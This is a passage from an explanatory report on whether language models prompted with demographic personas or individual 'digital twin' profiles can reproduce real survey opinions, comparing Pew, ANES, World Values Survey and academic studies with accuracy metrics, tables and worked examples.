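The evidence on opposing arguments comes from single prompts. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* recorded the stances of nine models, including GPT-5, then asked again with a one-sentence argument for the other side. For example, a model that had sided with Ukraine received Russia's justification for the invasion before the question. The study also tried arguments for both sides, reversed questions and other languages. Across all these methods, 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue kept the same stance, so the opposing argument alone can have changed at most 98, or 45%. No method changed any model's stance on whether the blockade of Qatar was justified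 or whether Palestinians are oppressed. However, one sentence of argument is much weaker pressure than a user who keeps objecting for an hour.

None of these experiments has the system prompt ask for one stance and the user ask for the opposite. In the *DIAL* scores, a request had a similar effect in either position for most traits, but each position was tested without a competing request in the other. Liu and colleagues' incongruous personas come closer to a conflict, because the persona's group suggests one stance and the rest of the prompt asks for another. In politics, the model followed the explicit request about three times in four. An operator who only gives a chatbot a conservative persona might therefore find that it argues for liberal policies when a user plainly asks it to. Naming the stance in the system prompt should make this less likely, but how much less depends on how the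 developer trained the model to weigh the operator's instructions against the user's.

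## Comparisons with polls: prompts that name a demographic group

Researchers check whether a persona prompt produces a group's real opinions by giving a model the group's name and questions from a survey of real people, then comparing the model's answers with the group's. They can compare the distribution of answers to each question, how widely the answers spread, or how answers to different questions correlate. Models do much better on some of these comparisons than on others, which explains a good part of a dispute that began in 2022.

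### Scoring a match

The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which Lutz and colleagues also used. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turn it into a score called alignment:

alignment = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

In this invented example, a group says how much easy access to guns contributes to gun violence, and four models try to match its answers.

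| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | | |
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 15% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 15% | 35% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Model C | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model D | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Models A and B both misplace 30% of the answers, but B scores lower because it moves them from one end of the scale to the other. Total variation distance, a simpler measure, counts only the share of misplaced answers, so it is 0.30 for both models.

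Model C always gives the group's most common answer, and model D picks at random. Both get an alignment of 0.75, so a score of 0.85 on a question like this is only 0.10 higher than a model would get by picking at random.

### Silicon samples of American voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) opened the optimistic side of the dispute with *Out of One, Many*, a study of GPT-3, a 2020 model. They argued that a language model contains many biases and that the right prompt can select the bias of a particular group. They called this property algorithmic fidelity, defined as how accurately a model's patterns linking ideas, attitudes and social background match those in human groups.

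Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for judging whether a language model can stand in for human survey respondents. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the persona from the answers. The answers should also follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. The relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. They set no numerical thresholds, but asked for repeated support from different groups and data sources.

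The people who write online are not a representative sample of voters. To correct for this, Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory for each participant in a real survey and had GPT-3 continue it. They called the method silicon sampling:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The model supplies votes for a mix of backstories taken from the survey. This corrects the mix of people, but not any mistakes the model makes about how a given kind of person votes.

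The main data came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. The backstories included each person's party, ideology, race, gender, age, churchgoing and interest in politics. The lower four rows of the table show how often GPT-3 picked the same candidate as the real person.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share of the vote, ANES | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
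| Republican share of the vote, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Same candidate: everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Same candidate: strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Same candidate: weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Same candidate: independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

Strong partisans' votes are easy to predict from their backstories, since nearly all strong partisans vote for their own party. For independents, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find these voters the hardest to predict. For the 2020 election, GPT-3 matched more individual voters than for earlier elections but was six points off on the overall result, which would be a serious error in an election poll.

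In another test, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought that 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists came from people. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

For the last criterion, the prompt contained eleven of a real person's survey answers, and GPT-3 supplied the twelfth. Argyle and colleagues measured how strongly each of the eleven was associated with the twelfth, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. GPT-3's values differed from the human ones by only 0.026 on average, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But this prompt contains a great deal of information about the person. The test doesn't show that GPT-3 would get the relationships between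 answers right if the prompt said only "a Republican" and the model had to supply all twelve.

### Sixty groups and nine models

Santurkar and colleagues used much shorter prompts and many more questions. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew surveys, along with answers from 60 groups of Americans. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and treated the probabilities each model gave to the answer letters (A, B, C and so on) as its distribution of answers.

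They first measured representativeness, or how closely a model's default answers match the public's. Even the least typical of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The models without post-training were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, but later work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggests that this was because those models answered almost at random. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly. OpenAI's published figures show that almost none of the people who rated responses for its post-training were over 65, which may partly explain the poor match for that group.

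To measure steerability, the researchers named one of 22 groups in the prompt and asked 500 especially divisive questions. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the models still matched the same groups worst. Even this modest gain is a generous estimate, because the researchers tried three ways of naming the group and kept the best one for each question. A pollster who doesn't know the real answers couldn't tell which one was best.

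The third measure was consistency, the share of topics on which the group closest to a model is also the closest overall. Scores were fairly low. For example, text-davinci-003, OpenAI's newest model in the study, gave liberal answers on most topics but was closer to conservatives on religion.

The same model typically gave one option a probability above 0.99, and put approval of Joe Biden above 99%. Its most common answers looked like a good match for Democrats, but real Democrats disagree with one another far more, so this is a strong case of flattening.

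These results are compatible with Argyle and colleagues' success. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 each voter's party and had it choose between two candidates, while Santurkar and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce exactly how a whole group's answers split over several options, on hundreds of issues.

### Good averages with too little spread

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT personas and asked how warmly it felt towards 11 social and political groups, on a scale known as a feeling thermometer. Its average scores were close to those of real Americans in the 2016–2020 ANES surveys, but the scores varied less from one synthetic respondent to the next. Statistical models fitted to the synthetic data often gave significantly different results from the same models fitted to the human data. The answers also changed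 with small changes in the prompt, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later.

An invented example shows why the spread matters even when the averages are right. Suppose Republicans rate a group 10 points higher than Democrats on a 100-point thermometer, and ratings within each party have a standard deviation of 25. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Republican gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen Democrat about 61% of the time. If a simulation gets both averages right but has a standard deviation of 10, the figure rises to 76%, which makes the parties look much further apart than they are. The margin of error also shrinks by more than half, so a pollster would be overconfident.

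Results also vary with how a study is set up. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices that every such study has to make: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and how the prompt presents the answer scales. A researcher with human data can try many combinations and report the one that matches best, but a pollster without such data cannot know which combination that is.

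### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

All these studies assumed that a model's individual answers, or their probabilities, reveal what it has learned about a group. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested this assumption by getting the same information in three ways. It recorded the probabilities of the answer letters, told the model to write a sequence of 30 answers from members of the group, and asked the model what percentage of the group would choose each option.

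They first gave the models a prompt stating a coin's bias. The models' probabilities for the next flip were badly wrong, as Gupta and colleagues found with smaller models. The models came much closer to the stated bias when asked for 30 flips or for the percentages.

The same happened with opinions. The table shows the total variation distance from the real answers, averaged over three sets of questions and over prompts with and without examples of the group's real answers.

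| How the model expresses the group's answers | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the percentages | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| Writes 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Letter probabilities | 0.550 | not tested | 0.495 |
| Letter probabilities, temperature adjusted | 0.273 | not tested | 0.469 |

Giving every option the same percentage would produce an error of 0.363. GPT-4's letter probabilities are less accurate than that, so they seem to be no guide to these groups' opinions, but the percentages it states are fairly accurate. Meister and colleagues call the difference between stating percentages and writing 30 answers the knowledge-to-simulation gap. It was 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Claude Opus. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because even 30 draws from the real distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

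Meister and colleagues conclude that studies based on letter probabilities, including Santurkar and colleagues' work, underestimated the models. This is right if the aim is to find out what a model has learned. But a pollster who collects one answer from each of a thousand synthetic respondents is sampling from those letter probabilities, so the worse figure is the relevant one for that poll.

The researchers also had people guess the answers of the same groups. On the two sets of American questions, the guesses were off by 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. Doing better than people is only weak evidence that GPT-4 could replace a poll. People are known to misjudge the views of the opposing party, and their guesses about Republicans would not be an acceptable substitute for polling Republicans.

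Pollsters could ask the model for percentages and use a random number generator to draw the answers. This would give better distributions of answers to each question, but drawing each question separately would lose the correlations between answers, as in the earlier example of the two camps.

### Testing the correlation structure

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested marginal distributions and correlation structure on the same data. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious attitudes. The ten groups were men, women, people over 30, older people, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and Middle Easterners.

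The study compared two ways of steering Phi-3-mini, a small open model. One was a persona prompt asking it to answer as a member of a demographic group. The other was OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 with a separate set of fine-tuned weights for each group, trained on posts from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. Each version answered every question 500 times, with the options reversed in half the runs. This was necessary because reversing the options moved the average answer by about a fifth of the scale.

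Fine-tuning and persona prompts both brought the marginal distributions closer to the real ones, except that the persona prompt didn't help for liberals. Fine-tuning did better for eight of the ten groups. It also increased the variety of answers, often beyond the human level, while persona prompts reduced it. With the liberal persona, the model gave the same answer all 500 times on 17 questions, compared with 10 questions when the prompt named no group.

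To measure correlation structure, Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to 175 questions, leaving out 18 whose options have no order. For every pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the averages across the ten groups. If groups that value religion more also value obedience more, the correlation for that pair is positive. There are about 15,000 such correlations for the real groups and as many for each simulation. A simulation's final score is the correlation between its set of correlations and the real set.

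| | Persona prompt | Fine-tuning | Shuffled real data | Two halves of the real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the real marginal distributions (0 is perfect) | 0.219 | 0.198 | | |
| Match of correlations between questions (1 is perfect) | 0.158 | 0.090 | −0.004 | 0.999 |
| Match of correlations between 12 broad topics (1 is perfect) | 0.240 | −0.018 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

The last two columns show the expected scores for data without any structure and for a near-perfect simulation. Both methods score much closer to the data without structure. The persona prompt reproduced the pattern slightly better, though fine-tuning had smaller errors in the size of correlations between individual questions. Williams and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that separate weights for each group let the simulated groups diverge, while a persona prompt draws all of them from the same model.

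A small invented example shows how good marginals can hide such a failure. Suppose support for two policies in three groups is as follows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, real and simulated | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Policy B, real | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Policy B, simulated | 50% | 45% | 40% |

The simulation is wrong by only 3.3 percentage points on average. But in the real data, the groups that like policy A also like policy B (a correlation of +1), while in the simulation they dislike it (a correlation of −1).

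The example also shows that the test is harsh. A correlation ignores the size of differences between groups, so where men and women have almost the same average, a tiny error can reverse their order. The test also compares group averages, not individuals, because the model answered each question separately. It can't show whether the simulated Germans who value religion are the ones who value obedience. To find out, Williams and colleagues suggest generating whole questionnaires, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones.

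Their results come from one model with under 4 billion parameters and one persona wording, in English. Larger models may do better, but the problem seems to persist. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which also examined the relationships between answers, tested a fast and a slow method of generating silicon samples with GPT 5.4. The fast method was at least as good as the slow one, but both produced samples that diverged meaningfully from the human ones.

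### Prompts in the group's own language

A prompt's language can also indicate a group. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues, using letter probabilities, reported that translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring Claude's answers closer to those of people who speak those languages. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, repeated the test with stated percentages, eight models and eight languages. They used 144 questions from the World Values Survey and ten countries that had each run the survey in a single language.

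The table shows the average alignment for the two countries they report in most detail.

| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Country named | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Country named, with five real results | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Across all ten countries, switching to the local language helped in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. In this table, switching the language without naming the country helps about as much as naming the country in English, and doing both works better than either alone. The paper's abstract, however, describes language as more effective than existing steering methods.

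Most of the models in the average are older. For GPT-5, the newest, using the local language made almost no difference once the prompt named the country. Its alignment rose from 0.895 to 0.898 for China and stayed at 0.913 for Germany. A plausible explanation is that the language mainly helps weaker models identify which country the question is about. Language alone also can't distinguish countries that share one, such as Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, which were all in the study.

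### Which groups and questions do best

When the prompt named no country, DeepSeek-R1's answers were closest to those of people in the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and furthest from those of people in Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). They were not especially close to those of people in China, where the model's developer is based. Liu and colleagues also compared each country's answers with the average across all countries, which matched most countries better than the model did.

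*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a result from the European Social Survey in which naming a country in the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The improvement varied substantially between questions.

Models match a group's answers most easily on questions that divide people along party lines, at least when the prompt names the party. Meister and colleagues also asked 346 people how likely they were to read various books. Naming a party improved the models' answers less on these questions than on political ones. It also led the models to stereotype Democrats as keen readers. On average, simulated Democrats had a 13% chance of saying they were very unlikely to read a book, compared with 33% for real Democrats. Including the group's real answers to five similar questions in the prompt greatly reduced this error.

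Some survey questions lead both people and models to give the socially respectable answer. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reworded eight ANES questions to reduce this bias. The simulated answers moved closer to the real ones on climate change, racial diversity, drug addiction and gay marriage in both the 2020 and 2024 surveys, but not on income inequality, gun regulation or health insurance. The study used only one model, but the answers improved on the same questions in both years, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

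### When the poll is in the training data

Pew, the ANES and the World Values Survey publish their results online, where developers collect training text. A model's training data may therefore include the percentage of Republicans who hold some view, and the model may repeat that figure when prompted. Its answer would match the poll, but the match wouldn't show that the model could predict the answers to a new question. Asking for percentages might make the problem worse, because published tables contain percentages.

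A survey taken after a model's training data ends can rule out memorised results. GPT-3's data ended in 2019, so it can't have seen how Americans voted in 2020, yet it picked the right candidate for 89% of survey respondents. However, party loyalties change little in four years, so a model that had only learned the 2016 pattern would also have done well. The test therefore gives little indication of how a model would handle a new issue.

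The survey about books is another useful check, since Meister and colleagues collected the answers themselves. The models had more difficulty with it than with the political questions, but so did the people who guessed the groups' answers, and they presumably hadn't memorised Pew's tables. The difficulty is therefore partly that someone's party is a weaker guide to their taste in books than to their views on guns. The models may also have relied on memorised polls for the political questions.

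In Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, researchers from across the polling industry submitted questions for a new survey of 2,000 American adults. The synthetic sample did not reproduce the human patterns on either political or non-political questions. Because the answers were new, this is a better test of prediction than an old Pew survey. However, the report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result.

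So a match with old polls is weak evidence of accuracy on new questions. Supporters of simulation can reply that it doesn't have to replace the survey. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that human samples are expensive, hard to make representative and distorted by people who don't respond, and that simulations are useful for pilot studies. Argyle and colleagues proposed using silicon samples to try out questions before a real survey, and their word-list test cost only $29. A wrong answer does less harm at that stage because the real survey can correct it.

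For published estimates, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, note that researchers have little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about people. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) studies a correction called rectification, which uses a small human sample to remove the model's average error:

estimate = average synthetic answer + average of (human answer − synthetic answer)

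The first average covers a large number N of synthetic respondents, and the second covers the n real people in the sample. The variance of the estimate is roughly

Var(synthetic answer) / N + Var(human answer − synthetic answer) / n

Synthetic respondents are easy to generate, so N can be huge and the first term almost disappears. The second term shrinks only if the model predicts individual people well, and knowing someone's group helps little with that. Suppose rent control has 60% support in one half of a population and 40% in the other. A survey of 200 people has a margin of error of about 6.9 percentage points. If a model's prediction for each person is the exact level of support in their half, rectification reduces the margin to 6.8 points.

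## Comparisons with polls: prompts that describe real individuals

A prompt that names only a group gives every simulated member the same description, so it contains no information about how one Ohio farmer differs from another. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from a detailed profile of one real person, which may include that person's answers to hundreds of other questions. If group prompts are inaccurate because they leave out too much, twins should be far more accurate.

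The Bayesian theory of prompting gives some reason for optimism, because a single source is the easiest target for a prompt. But a profile helps with a new question only if it contains relevant information. For example, a person's voting record helps a lot in predicting their opinion of the president but very little in predicting how well they sleep.

### Building a twin

Researchers start with people who have already completed a long survey or interview. They put one person's answers in a prompt as text, instruct the model to answer as that person, and add new questions. They usually don't change the model's weights. The real person can answer the new questions too, so researchers can compare the model's answers with that person's own.

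Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes an elaborate version, in which Pew made twins of members of its American Trends Panel, a randomly selected group of US adults who regularly take its surveys. The basic profile covered age, race, income, county, religious attendance, party, ideology and votes in 2022 and 2024, among other things. Pew added the person's 71 answers from a 2025 survey of political attitudes, on questions such as whether most people can be trusted and whether to consider cutting Social Security benefits for future retirees. GPT-5.1 then took the role of a social scientist and wrote observations about what the profile implied but didn't state, which Pew also included in the prompt.

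Claude Opus 4.6 answered for each twin one question at a time, with the earlier questions and answers kept in the prompt. Each twin got the questions in the same random order as the real respondent it was based on, and in Spanish if that respondent had taken the survey in Spanish. Pew repeated three of its 2026 surveys this way, with 6,700 twins for January, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April.

Pew acknowledges that asking the model for percentages is generally more accurate. It chose to ask for individual answers instead because analysts can break them down by party, age or race, as they would with a real survey, and see where the model is wrong.

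### An average error of 12 points

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 12 points over nearly 300 questions. The error was 16 points for Republicans and 15 for Black adults. For comparison, a simple random sample of 5,000 people has a margin of error of 1.4 points.

The twins agreed with one another far more than real people did. When asked whether the United States or China benefits more from their trade, 98% of twins chose China, compared with 42% of real adults. Another 24% of real adults thought both countries benefit equally, and 19% weren't sure. Every twin said China has been getting stronger in recent years, compared with 62% of people, and 92% of twins said Iran's influence has stayed the same, compared with 33% of people. On 47% of the questions, the Pew Research Center found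 at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened in the three human surveys. Answers were missing from questions about daily life as well as opinions. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less a night, or ten hours or more, though 7% of Americans report one or the other.

These twins had thousands of different profiles, so a 98% result means the profiles made almost no difference to the answer. The model's initial log-odds for "China" were so high that an individual's details rarely lowered them enough to change the answer.

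Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the twins also overstated the differences between groups. The table shows some of the figures by party for the president and two issues then in the news, from Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026). Each group includes independents who lean towards that party.

| | Democrats, real | Democrats, twins | Republicans, real | Republicans, twins | Gap, real | Gap, twins |
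|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance (April) | 5% | 8% | 69% | 88% | 64 | 80 |
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | 9% | 9% | 67% | 93% | 58 | 84 |
| US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties | 19% | 10% | 65% | 94% | 46 | 84 |
| Conflict will make Iranians worse off | 56% | 94% | 17% | 13% | 39 | 81 |
| Acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 11% | 1% | 67% | 35% | 56 | 34 |
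| Acceptable to film immigration officers | 88% | 99% | 60% | 72% | 28 | 27 |

On Iran, the simulated parties were up to twice as far apart as the real ones. On face coverings, the real gap was large, but the simulated gap was smaller because the model badly underestimated Republican support. The direction of the error may also depend on the system. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the model pulled every party towards an even split.

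The twins also overestimated Trump's approval, giving 46% in both January and April, when the figures among real adults were 37% and 34%. Nearly all of the error came from Republicans. Repeating Pew's previous human result would have been much more accurate. The 40% from autumn 2025 and the 37% from January were each only 3 points above the next result. One likely reason for the twins' error is that a profile records the past. A person who voted for Trump in 2024 but has since stopped approving of him still has a twin whose prompt describes a Trump voter.

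Pew also told the model that a realistic respondent may not know about some topics and may get facts wrong. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) shows that twins still chose "not sure" on only 4% of opinion questions that offered it, compared with 16% for people. On a question about what the First Amendment guarantees, 98% of twins correctly chose freedom of the press, but only 52% of people did.

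Pew ran the models at a low reasoning setting and says that newer models or better ways of building twins could reduce the error. It also says that misses were especially common on events after the model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. The conflict with Iran began on 28 February 2026, so Opus 4.6 can hardly have learned from its training how Americans reacted. But the cut-off doesn't explain the overall average. Pew had asked more than 120 of the questions before, some of them for years, and the average error on those was also 12 points.

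### Two models, two publics

Pew ran the January survey with GPT-5.1 as well, using the same profiles. The average error was 13.3 points, against 11.4 for Opus. But the models made different mistakes, as these figures from the Pew Research Center show:

| | Real adults | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
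| Their side in politics has been losing more than winning | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |

GPT-5.1 tended to pick the ends of a scale, while Opus tended to pick the middle. Republicans therefore seemed fervent in GPT-5.1's answers but lukewarm in Opus's, and two pollsters with identical data about the same people could have published opposite accounts of the party. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which each model came within 5 points, and the two lists have little in common. Neither model was better at any particular kind of question, so a pollster can't tell in advance which one to trust on a given question.

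The abortion question also shows that an average error can be uninformative. Across the four options, which ranged from legal in all cases to illegal in all cases, Opus was off by an average of 10.5 points and GPT-5.1 by 10. Yet Opus got the balance between legal and illegal almost right, while GPT-5.1 put a slight majority on the wrong side. Giving each option 25% would have been off by about 8 points, less than either model.

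### Nineteen new studies

Most of Pew's questions were about politics. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins on a much wider range of behaviour. It used a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each spent about two and a half hours answering over 500 questions on their personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and background. Of these people, 1,784 took part in at least one of 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. As each person's twin, GPT-4.1 answered the same questions with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt.

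Peng and colleagues scored the twins in two main ways. For one answer,

accuracy = 1 − |human answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. To see what the profile contributed, they repeated the test with less information in the prompt.

| What the prompt contained about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
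|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 points above the 63% that random answers get. The full profile brought no significant gain in accuracy over 14 facts such as age, income and party, but it did raise the correlation. This is possible because accuracy measures how close each answer is to the person's own, while correlation measures how well the answers track differences between people. Suppose three people answer 1, 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale. Twins that answer 3, 5 and 7 are off by 2 points each but put the people in the right order. A model that answers 3 for everyone is off by only 1.3 points on average but doesn't distinguish between them.

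Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is low. If the answers follow a bell curve, using the twins to predict which of two people will score higher gives the right answer about 56% of the time, compared with 55% using the demographic facts and 50% guessing at random. The twins' average answers were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as averaging the answers of ten real people.

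Changing the setup hardly helped. The researchers tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek, as well as a model trained specifically to predict human behaviour and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original dataset. The ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature zero had the highest correlation, 0.232. Summaries a tenth as long as the profiles did about as well as the full text.

Peng and colleagues group the errors into five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale of length 1, the twins' answers were an average of 0.252 from the person's, but only 0.175 from those of a model with no information about the person. They were closer still (0.132) to the answers of twins given only demographic facts, which the researchers count as stereotyping. Both comparisons are somewhat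 biased against the twins, because people don't give the same answer every time. In an earlier test on the same dataset, people's answers to repeated questions agreed at about 0.82, so even a perfect twin might be around 0.18 from the person.

The third distortion, representation bias, is that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The fourth is ideological. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people than the originals' answers did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more favorable views of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. These leanings probably come from the model's default stances, which the profiles did not override.

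The last one, hyper-rationality, resembles Pew's result on constitutional knowledge. Twins tended to know the right answers and avoided some well-known errors of judgment. For instance, people often stick with the preselected option, but twins did not do this in a newly designed experiment. They did it strongly in a classic version of the experiment, probably because the published result was in GPT-4.1's training data. A researcher who validates twins on famous experiments may therefore overestimate their accuracy.

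### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) are much more optimistic in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running academic survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. The first version of the study reported results from GPT-4o, but the current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than either of Pew's.

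The table shows how often each method picked the exact answer that a person had given to the GSS questions.

| Method | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

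People match their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so Park and colleagues use that figure as the benchmark. The best twins reach 92% of this benchmark. As with Peng and colleagues' accuracy, that percentage needs caution, because giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75%. Still, the improvement over demographic facts is large, and much shorter interviews may do nearly as well, since the interview twins still got 67.1% right with 80% of the transcript removed at random.

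Richer profiles also reduced most of the distortions. Park and colleagues measured eight, and on seven of them, adding interviews and survey answers closed about half of the gap between demographic twins and people. The standard deviation of the twins' answers rose from 70% of the human figure to 87%. The average strength of correlation between pairs of questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, closer to the 0.12 in the human data. Twins with both sources also agreed more often with the person they were modeled on (73%) than with a model that knew nothing about that person (64%), whereas Peng and colleagues found the reverse. The gap in accuracy between education groups shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7.

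None of the distortions disappeared, though, and some remained large. In the five experiments, the best twins exaggerated the treatment effects by a median factor of 4.9. In the economic games, they did no better than twins with only demographic facts or than predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues added the survey-based twins and the distortion measures after registering their original plan, so these results are more exploratory than the interview results.

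### Why the results differ

Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 version of the interview study calculated correlations across questions for each person, while they calculated theirs across people for each question. A correlation across questions can be high without any knowledge of individuals. Almost everyone brushes their teeth more often than they go to church, and goes to church more often than to the opera, so one generic set of answers would correlate well with each person's habits without showing who goes to the opera. This objection doesn't explain the current GSS figures, however, because a generic set of answers gets at most 59.3% there.

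How closely the profile relates to the question matters more. In the survey condition, Park and colleagues removed the question a twin was answering but left the person's other GSS answers, which cover related subjects, in the prompt. They also dropped 27 GSS questions that duplicated something in the interview. Even then, the interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, used personality scores and similar data to predict reactions to completely new studies.

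Both groups also trained decision trees, a conventional statistical method, on other people's answers to the same question, which helps separate the effect of the profile from that of the model. On the GSS, the trees got 72.6% right, almost the same as the best twins. On Peng and colleagues' outcomes, trees with the full profiles and 650 people to learn from stayed below a correlation of 0.29. The trees did well and poorly in the same places as the twins, so much of the difference comes from how well the profiles could predict the answers at all. The economic games fit this explanation too, since a life story may be little help in predicting what someone will do with a few dollars.

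The choice of model probably matters less. Park and colleagues report that interviews and surveys reduced some distortions more with Opus 5.5 than with GPT-4o, but Peng and colleagues found no improvement with the newer models they tried. More reasoning may not help much either. Park and colleagues compared reasoning-effort settings on 64 participants and found no difference in accuracy.

Memorised survey results can't explain the gain over demographic twins, because published tables show how a population's answers divide, not how each person answered. However, three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded.

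Pew's 12-point error can be consistent with Park and colleagues' results, even though Pew's profiles contained a lot about politics and most of its questions were political. Pew's error is in population percentages, whereas Park and colleagues measured how well a model predicts individuals' answers, and a model can do well on individuals while getting the percentages wrong. Suppose 70% of people would answer "yes" to a question. A model that answers "yes" for every twin is right about 70% of individuals but misses the population figure by 30 points. A model that answers "yes" for a random 70% of twins gets the population figure exactly right but is right about only 58% of individuals.

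The three studies' errors in averages are closer to each other than you would expect from the headlines. On a yes/no question with an even split, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points. On that scale, Peng and colleagues' twins were off by about 18 points, Park and colleagues' demographic twins by 16, and Park and colleagues' best twins by 8. Pew's 12-point error was calculated differently, so the comparison is rough, but none of these errors would be acceptable in an opinion poll.

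### Correcting the twins with a small human sample

A pollster can't remove errors of this kind by adding more twins. In Verasight's test, going from 500 twins to 5,000 changed the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. Rectification can remove them. Here, that means measuring the average human-minus-twin difference in a small random sample of the people who have twins, then adding it to the average for all the twins.

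In this invented example, 5,000 twins answer whether they approve of the president, and 46% do. The pollster then interviews 200 of the originals:

| | Twin approves | Twin does not approve |
|---|---|---|
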